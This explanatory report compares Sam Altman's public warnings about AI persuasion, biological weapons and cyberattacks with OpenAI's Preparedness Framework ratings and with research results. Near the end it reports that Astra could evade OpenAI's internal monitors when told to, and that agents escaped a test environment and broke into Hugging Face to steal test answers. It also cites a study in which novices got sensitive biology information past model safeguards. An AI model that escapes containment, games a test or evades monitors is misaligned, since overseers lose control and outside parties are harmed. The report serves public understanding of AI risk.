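# Sam Altman's warnings about AI persuasion, biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud

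## Altman, OpenAI and the prediction of superhuman persuasion

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015, while he was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Since 2023 he has warned of four dangers in particular: AI that is better than people at changing minds, AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and AI that defeats the checks banks use to verify a customer's identity. His company builds the technology he warns about, so readers can compare each warning with what OpenAI then did.

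Much of that comparison relies on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models and deciding what safeguards they need. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered self-copying and unaided AI research. It graded a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high or critical after safeguards, or keep developing one that still scored critical.

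The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) at two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical opens an unprecedented new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. In August 2026, OpenAI promised a further revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, it was still using the Critical threshold when it gave its model Astra that rating for cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* explains.

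### Three "scary categories"

Altman sorts the dangers more loosely. On 22 July 2025 he spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital, where an audience member asked what kept him up at night. He named three "scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

One of Altman's fears was that a bad actor would get superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, before everyone else had a system strong enough to defend them. His examples were a bioweapon, an attack on the American power grid and a raid on the financial system. He was less worried about loss of control, where an AI resists being switched off, though he called it a very grave concern if it happened.

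Altman found the remaining category, in which models "accidentally take over the world", the hardest to picture. In this scenario, people come to rely on systems they can't understand, without anyone intending a takeover. He gave the present-day example of young people who say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and the future example of a president who can't understand a model's reasoning but can't do better than to follow its advice.

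Persuasion does not appear by name on this list, though Altman had put it near the top two years earlier. Fraud, which he had raised earlier in the same talk, does not appear by name either.

### From the Senate to X

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Josh Hawley, who had been reading a paper on language models that predict opinion survey results, asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use such predictions to influence voters. Altman replied that the models' more general ability to manipulate, persuade and supply one-on-one disinformation was "one of my areas of greatest concern" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He said the problem would be like Photoshop, which fooled people until they learned to doubt pictures, "but on steroids". He wanted disclosure rules, some regulation and public education.

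Later in the May 2023 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman would have preferred to answer in writing afterwards, but when pressed he named the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence" a person's behaviour or beliefs, the ability to help create novel biological agents, and "things like that". He had separately suggested to Senator John Kennedy testing whether a model can copy itself and escape.

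On 24 October 2023, Altman posted on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

Altman predicted only the order of events, with superhuman persuasion coming "well before" superhuman general intelligence. The forecast would be correct if they arrived in 2030 and 2040, or in 2024 and 2027. Altman gave no date, did not say how long "well before" is, and defined neither capability. The missing definition of persuasion matters most, because he could have meant at least three human benchmarks, and whether an AI counts as superhuman depends on which one is used.

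The easiest benchmark for superhuman persuasion is to change more minds than a random member of the public would in the same conversation. A harder one is to outperform a professional, or at least someone with a financial stake in the result. The hardest is to outperform any human at the scale of a population. Cost matters there as well as skill, since no canvasser can hold a million separate conversations. OpenAI's staff noted in the 2023 framework that strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human effort, while a model can produce content as persuasive as its ability allows at almost no cost.

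The same document, which OpenAI released eight weeks after the post, also comes closest to an official definition of superhuman persuasion. OpenAI rated a model as medium if it was as persuasive as a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual", and high if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". It reserved "superhuman" for the critical level, at which a model can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. If Altman used the word in that sense, he was making a very strong prediction.

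### What the trials measured

OpenAI's early tests used the average-person benchmark. For the system card of its o1 model, the safety report published with the release, OpenAI (2024) had people compare arguments by models with arguments by humans. Its models scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a given model response had about an 80 to 90 per cent chance of being judged more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" as the 95th percentile and reported that no model had reached it. The test measured how persuasive an argument seemed to raters, which may not be the same as whether it changes anyone's mind.

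*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 900 Americans debated a set topic online against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81 per cent higher (95 per cent interval, 26 to 161 per cent) when the opponent was GPT-4 with those facts than when it was a human without them. In cases where the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

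That win was over ordinary people in a short, rather artificial debate, and the model had help. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about opponents who had a reason to try hard. In a quiz with 1,242 participants, a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with the quiz taker and argued for a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus. Quiz takers went along with the model about 7.6 percentage points more often than with the human persuaders. But online volunteers offered a bonus are still not professional persuaders such as trial lawyers, and steering someone on a trivia question is far from changing their politics.

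*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reported a much larger study, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuading model with a control group who had not. Extra training for persuasiveness raised the effect by up to 51 per cent and a better prompt by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little, which is hard to reconcile with the debate result. The strongest combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had initially disagreed. It worked largely by packing in factual claims, and the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. In the conversations the team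 followed up, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

Sixteen points is a large shift, measured against a control group that heard no argument. It shows how far a model can move people, but not whether a skilled human could have moved them just as far.

Persuasion looks harder in real elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to talk with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The 3.9-point shift is small, but it is roughly four times what earlier research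 found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Professionals make those advertisements, so this is some evidence of how AI compares with professional persuaders, though it compares a conversation with a short video and draws on separate experiments.

A 4-point shift on such a scale changes a voter's choice only if the voter started within 4 points of the midpoint, so the share of voters who switch need not be 4 per cent. In an invented electorate of one million, 505,000 people support candidate A and 495,000 support candidate B. B's campaign gets a fifth of A's voters, 101,000 people, to talk with a model, and each moves 4 points towards B. If 6 per cent of them started within 4 points of the midpoint, 6,060 people switch and B wins by 2,120 votes.

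If the conversations happen a month before polling day and 40 per cent of the shift survives, only about 2,420 voters still switch and A wins by roughly 5,200, assuming those wavering voters were evenly spread over the 4 points. The result also depends on A having no chatbot of its own and on 101,000 opponents agreeing to talk to B's. That is probably the least realistic number here, since participants in trials are paid to listen.

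Altman's prediction that AI would be superhuman at persuasion before general intelligence has held, almost trivially, if the comparison is with an average person. GPT-4 was already on the market when he wrote his post, and it is not superhuman at general intelligence. If the comparison is with professionals, the evidence favors his prediction but doesn't settle it, because none of these four trials compared a model directly with an experienced canvasser or negotiator.

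OpenAI's 2023 framework sets the strictest standard for superhuman persuasion, which is convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest. By that standard, the prediction looks worse than when Altman made it, because nothing in the trials comes close and other abilities have advanced quickly. In July 2025 Altman told the Federal Reserve audience that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Persuasion that meets the standard could still come before AI that outperforms people at everything, but it is getting hard to see how it could come well before.

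The trials tested models from 2023 to 2025. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well be more persuasive too, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and prompting mattered more than model size.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI is well placed to fill that gap, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It had committed to publishing test results for each tracked category with every major release, so the change also ended its obligation to publish a persuasion score.

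The company gave two reasons. The first was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in the revised framework. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with older tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say which of the five persuasion risks fail to meet. The second reason was that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from.

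*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that instead of tracking persuasion, OpenAI would rely on the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also created a lower tier of "research categories" for dangers that need more study before anyone can measure them well. It put nuclear and radiological threats in this tier, but not persuasion.

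Critics objected at once. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, argued that it ignored context, since persuasion can be far more dangerous for some groups, such as children or people living under authoritarian governments. An outside safety researcher, speaking anonymously, sided with OpenAI. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, and said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

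The measurement point is the weaker half of that defence, because OpenAI had itself produced a percentile for o1, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can measure changes of mind in tens of thousands of people. The severity point is stronger, because a manipulated election might do enormous damage that no one can count in deaths or dollars, and it is reasonable to call a policy built around mass casualties the wrong tool for it. But that argument doesn't explain why persuasion qualified in 2023, when the threshold was also hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people.

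Terms of service bind only OpenAI's customers. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to be roughly as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A campaign that wants a manipulative chatbot therefore doesn't need OpenAI's permission. This also weakens the critics' case, since a tracked category for persuasion would not have stopped that campaign either. Its main effect would have been to inform the public about how persuasive the strongest models had become.

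OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It sets tiers for the other three that describe what a model at each level can do, but sets none for manipulation. OpenAI called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeated its preference for monitoring after release over testing before it. The company still has no threshold for persuasion, which Altman once suggested to a senator as a threshold for licensing.

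### Persuasion that nobody intends

By then Altman was describing a different fear. On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him at a live recording, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). When Cowen asked about chatbots that feed users' delusions, Altman thought the problem was tiny, though not zero, and manageable. He worried more about the accidental takeover he had described at the Federal Reserve, and this time he explained how it could happen. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, then "it just subtly convinces you of something", without anyone intending it.

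Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified alongside Altman in 2023, had similarly told the senators that AI systems might manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that people might not notice.

AI persuasion could be dangerous even if a model had no superhuman skill in any single conversation. Human persuaders argue for so many different things that much of their influence cancels out, whereas a model with a slight bias pushes all its users in the same direction. Altman said in the same interview that about a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. In the invented election above, a shift of a point or two among all voters could have a larger effect than B's whole campaign, and most voters would never notice any attempt to persuade them.

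Cowen said that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade", and that he worried about this less than many of his friends in AI did. "I hope you're right," Altman replied. The American election results give Cowen some support, since a model that openly tried to persuade willing listeners moved likely Harris voters by a point and a half. But the trials all tested a model with the goal of persuading, in one or a few sittings, on people who had agreed to take part. To test what Altman described, researchers would have to give similar groups of people different models for a year or more, ask none of the models to persuade anyone, and see whether the groups' opinions drifted apart.

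## Warnings about AI and biological weapons

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 but kept testing whether its models could help with biological and chemical weapons. Altman had raised that danger in the Senate in 2023, and he raised it again at the Federal Reserve in July 2025. Over the next year he described much the same danger but stopped presenting it as something AI companies could handle by themselves.

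### From a company problem to a public one

In September 2025 the commentator Tucker Carlson asked Altman which downsides of AI worried him. Altman said he always worried most about the "unknown unknowns", and contrasted these with biology, a danger people could foresee. Models were "getting very good at bio", he said in The Tucker Carlson Show's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, and could help someone design a biological weapon or engineer another pandemic like Covid. He added that because the industry worried about this, it was thinking hard about prevention. Earlier in the interview he had called bioweapons an easy case for limiting what users can do. A curious biologist might have an innocent reason to ask ChatGPT how to make a novel virus, he said, but he still didn't think society should want it to help.

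On 24 March 2026 Altman wrote in a post that no company could handle the new threats alone. He explained why about two weeks later, in an interview that Axios published as *OpenAI's warning*. He said that as long as the best models belonged to "pretty responsible companies", those companies could limit misuse through training and filtering. But the world was not far from "incredibly capable open source models that are very good at biology". He said the idea of terrorist groups using such models to try to create novel pathogens was "no longer a theoretical thing", or would not be theoretical for much longer.

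In *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, the alarming line from that interview about "some random idiot" using a model to "conjure the next pandemic" was written by the journalists, Allen and VandeHei (2026), not spoken by Altman. In June 2026 Altman went further and signed a letter with the heads of rival companies asking Congress for a law.

### Who gets help, and with what

The Preparedness Framework separates two dangers that Altman tends to mention together. A model reaches the High capability level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach High even if rival chatbots already offer the same help.

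A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or if it can make a regulated or novel agent from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks by terrorists using known agents, and Critical with possibly millions of deaths. If a model reached Critical in biology, the 2025 framework would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

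AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI doesn't say whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them to meet the High threshold. Enabling 0.01 per cent would be a serious problem if enough people tried, while enabling all of them would be a catastrophe.

Both thresholds concern what a model can do, but making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials as well as information. Much of the skill is tacit, so people learn it by doing the work and rarely write it down. A beginner who follows a correct protocol may still fail without knowing why. OpenAI considers hands-on skill and troubleshooting one of the main bottlenecks for novices, so its tests for the High threshold concentrate on them.

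### OpenAI's ratings and safeguards

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) acknowledged that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that models were not yet creating unknown threats and that the company was more concerned about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

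A month later, OpenAI gave the first High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and applied the rating as a precaution. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025.

The rating was still precautionary in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra passed three of the four. It scored 56 per cent on 322 virology questions, while 36 human virologists had averaged 22 per cent. On unpublished laboratory protocols it scored 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a strong expert. It failed the test on published protocols, scoring 41 per cent against a pass mark of 54. On the remaining test it scored 63 per cent against a pass mark of 80, and passed only because OpenAI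 counts refusals as correct answers, in case the model knew the answer and withheld it, which raised the score to 90. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies might overturn the rating.

Astra scored below the required level on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical capability, which involve making predictions useful in biological design. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, where the required score was 0.60. OpenAI admitted that the required levels were hard to set and were based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

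Altman's April warning went further than his own company's ratings. He spoke of terrorists and novel pathogens, but five months later OpenAI judged that its best released model could not help even an expert create such a pathogen. Altman was looking ahead, and he said only that terrorists would *try*. Still, "no longer a theoretical thing" describes the danger of novices copying known agents much better than the danger of terrorists creating new ones.

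OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for models at the High level. It trains them to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones, such as questions about virology experiments, in general terms without usable steps. Separate systems monitor conversations and block suspicious answers, and human reviewers can suspend accounts or, in egregious cases, alert the police. OpenAI also protects the models' files against theft and pays experts to try to break through the whole system. Few of those experts know both biology and how to trick a model, so OpenAI pairs those who know one with those who know the other.

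Heidecke told Axios that catching 99 per cent of misuse, or even missing only one case in 100,000, would not be enough. At the second rate, ten out of a million dangerous requests would still get through. Strict filters also hinder legitimate scientists, so OpenAI gives vetted institutions fuller access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, for instance, describes how OpenAI sponsors trusted developers of biological defences to use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research.

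### Help on paper and help at the bench

OpenAI's troubleshooting tests compare a model with an expert, so they can't measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. Two studies from 2026 measured uplift directly and got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use language models, and a control group had only the internet. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as the control group (95 per cent interval, 2.6 to 6.9 times). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had worked without AI. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the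 models' safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks with language models or with the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but together imitated the production of a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the model group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. The model group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that using a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling.

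Expert-level scores on computer-based tests evidently did not carry over to laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025. The laboratory trial is more relevant to weapons than those tests, because an attacker has to produce something physical. But it is weak evidence of safety, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect, and Astra is much more capable than anything its participants used.

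### The case for doubt

Sceptics can cite that trial and the historical record. Biological agents account for 0.02 per cent of terrorist attacks, according to a medical study that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and investigators blamed an expert, a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Altman also has every reason to hype the technology to raise money at higher valuations, as Allen and VandeHei noted. Warning that a model could start a pandemic makes it sound powerful.

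People usually reply that attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult, so their past rarity is weak evidence of how common they would be if they were easier. I think this is only a partial answer, because it assumes that would-be attackers exist and that lack of knowledge is what stops them.

In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. Even with efforts to reduce the risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Without those efforts, the figures exceeded 20 per cent.

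Both categories cover much more than biology, so these numbers are not forecasts of an engineered pandemic. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths *or* $100 billion in damage. A single severe hurricane can cause that much damage, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The estimates show that many specialists take the general danger seriously, but not how much of it comes from pathogens.

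### Open-weight models and DNA orders

OpenAI's strongest safeguards run on its own servers. When someone downloads an open-weight model, no company monitors the conversations and there is no account to suspend. The model may have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can undo that training, and the developer can't recall the file. OpenAI released open-weight models itself in August 2025, after its staff deliberately trained a copy to be dangerous in biology and found that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability level.

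This is the strongest part of Altman's argument. Even perfect safeguards at OpenAI would protect the public only until someone released an equally capable model without them. The company had made the same point in its June 2025 notice, where it called for better detection of new pathogens and stricter screening of DNA orders.

The signatories of the June 2026 letter want Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* pointed out, and specialised companies make such DNA to order. To screen an order, a company compares it with known sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is before shipping anything. The signatories also want Congress to require sellers to keep records of what they sold,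 so that investigators can trace an order later.

The safeguard works the same way whichever AI model the buyer used, if any, which helps explain its broad support. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, or NSCEB (2026), counted 69 signatories to the open letter, including DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) also lists Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

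Many DNA sellers already screen voluntarily, but a buyer rejected by one company can try another that doesn't screen. Screening can also fail. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, ran a test on evading DNA screening with a version of the model that lacked the usual refusals. The model gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks, although the reviewers had doubts about its reliability and weren't sure it would work in practice.

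When the letter arrived, Congress already had a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in February 2026. It would make sellers screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Later in June, Senator Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Altman at the 2023 hearing, quoted the letter when he raised the issue with the White House science office (Ossoff, 2026). The executive branch has since designed a screening policy for federally funded science, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* noted that only Congress can extend the rules to other buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, named congressional gridlock as an obstacle. She also argued that an American law could have effects well beyond the United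 States, because foreign sellers would have to screen to keep access to the American market.

Altman is less keen on rules for his own industry. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for more government regulation of AI, Altman disagreed, saying the industry would be giving up liberty for safety, SiliconANGLE reported. Putting the binding rules on DNA sellers is convenient for OpenAI. But a rule for American AI companies would do little about a model that someone has already downloaded, while a screening law could still stop that person from buying DNA.

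## The forecast of a world-shaking cyberattack

Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack needs no laboratory or materials, so Congress has no supplier to regulate, and a capable enough model could in principle carry out the whole attack. On 27 December 2025, while advertising for a new head of preparedness, Altman wrote on X that models were getting so good at computer security that "they are beginning to find critical vulnerabilities", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*. Critical vulnerabilities are software flaws that can give an intruder full or nearly full control of a system. Altman wanted someone who could help give defenders the models' security abilities while keeping attackers from using them, Fortune (2025) reported.

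On 23 January 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI would "soon" reach the High level for cybersecurity (CISO Marketplace, 2026). The company did so in February with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecast was specific and correct, but it was easy to get right because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and chose when to release the model.

### A possibility and a prediction

Altman's best-known cyber forecast comes from an interview with Mike Allen that Axios published on 6 April 2026, in which he also spoke of terrorists and novel pathogens. When Allen asked what the next models would be like, Altman said he suspected that cyberattacks would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate" within a year. Allen later said AI companies had told him there could well be "a world-shaking cyber attack this year", and added that Altman seemed to agree. "I think that's totally possible," Altman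 replied. He said avoiding it would take a tremendous amount of work by security companies, the major platforms and governments, Axios' recording shows.

"World-shaking" was Allen's word, and Altman agreed only that such an attack was possible. In the written version in *Axios AM*, Allen and VandeHei (2026) reversed the order of the two answers and combined them, which makes the possibility look like part of the prediction.

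Altman's "totally possible" is hard to disprove, since a year without such an attack is consistent with it. Suppose he meant a 20 per cent chance and a sceptic would have said 1 per cent. Altman would then have given a year without an attack an 80 per cent chance, and the sceptic 99 per cent. After such a year, someone who began it undecided between the two views should be only about 55 per cent confident in the sceptic's. It would be stronger evidence against Altman if the models of 2026 couldn't break into well-protected systems at all.

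Neither Altman nor Allen defined "world-shaking". Allen's only explanation was that the attack "would get people's attention", which is a much lower threshold than the "severe harm" that OpenAI's own framework covers.

The prediction of "significant threats" is firmer, because Altman expected them to arrive, and by April 2027. It would fail if defenders had met nothing from AI by then that required new work. But it is still vague, because a threat need not involve a successful attack. OpenAI could make the prediction come true by finding one of its own models dangerous and adding safeguards.

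### Why attackers may have the advantage for a time

The argument for worry is mostly about speed. A model can search software for flaws day and night, and an attacker who finds a usable one can try it immediately. Defenders have more to do, because the software's maker has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Hospitals and factories can't restart their machines whenever a patch arrives, and some old devices no longer get patches. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

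According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has found that the time between discovering a flaw and using it as a weapon has fallen to days and could shrink to hours. Defenders also have to be more careful with AI, because a defender's agent that crashes a machine may take down a hospital's records, while an attacker whose agent does so loses only a little time. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably grow.

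A good counter-argument is that defenders can run the same search. A software maker can run a model over its code before release and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect intruders and automate the response. The two bodies think organisations that prepare now could keep an advantage over attackers. Events up to September gave this view some support. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the summer, and Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

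How long the attackers' advantage lasts depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. Defenders can catch up if models eventually find nearly all of them, but may not if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed. Altman now leans towards the second view. At Stanford in October 2026, he said he no longer thought defenders could "just patch all the bugs", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* (2026). His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that it had found thousands of serious flaws. Altman said people patched some of those bugs but didn't allow for the models continuing to improve. He also expected models to find flaws in hardware, which a software update often can't fully repair.

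### What the models can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these abilities on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and that AISI saw the skill as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

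AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, and its design followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

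At the median price, someone could attack a hundred such networks for less than $17,000. But a real attacker would face more obstacles, because in the test AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result shows what the models can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what a criminal with an ordinary ChatGPT account could do.

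AISI judged that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI first applied that rating on 1 September, to GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

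Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second condition, though a network without defenders only loosely counts as a well-protected target. OpenAI had its own evidence for the first. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The security company Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier.

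The rating slowed OpenAI down for a few weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating and was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The company also added monitoring, which it estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

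When OpenAI tested whether models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Other safeguards would still have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

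These precautions became more urgent in July 2026, when agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI test environment. They broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project thought the models in that breach had already met the definition of Critical. If they were right, OpenAI should already have halted development under its own policy. Johnson admitted that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. Sol's failure on Zero Energy is some evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate that model only High, but we can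 infer little from it about the unreleased model that took part in the breach.

### The forecast against the record of 2026

By early December 2026, no world-shaking AI cyberattack had happened. The Hugging Face breach drew attention, but it hit one company, the models were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI shut them down.

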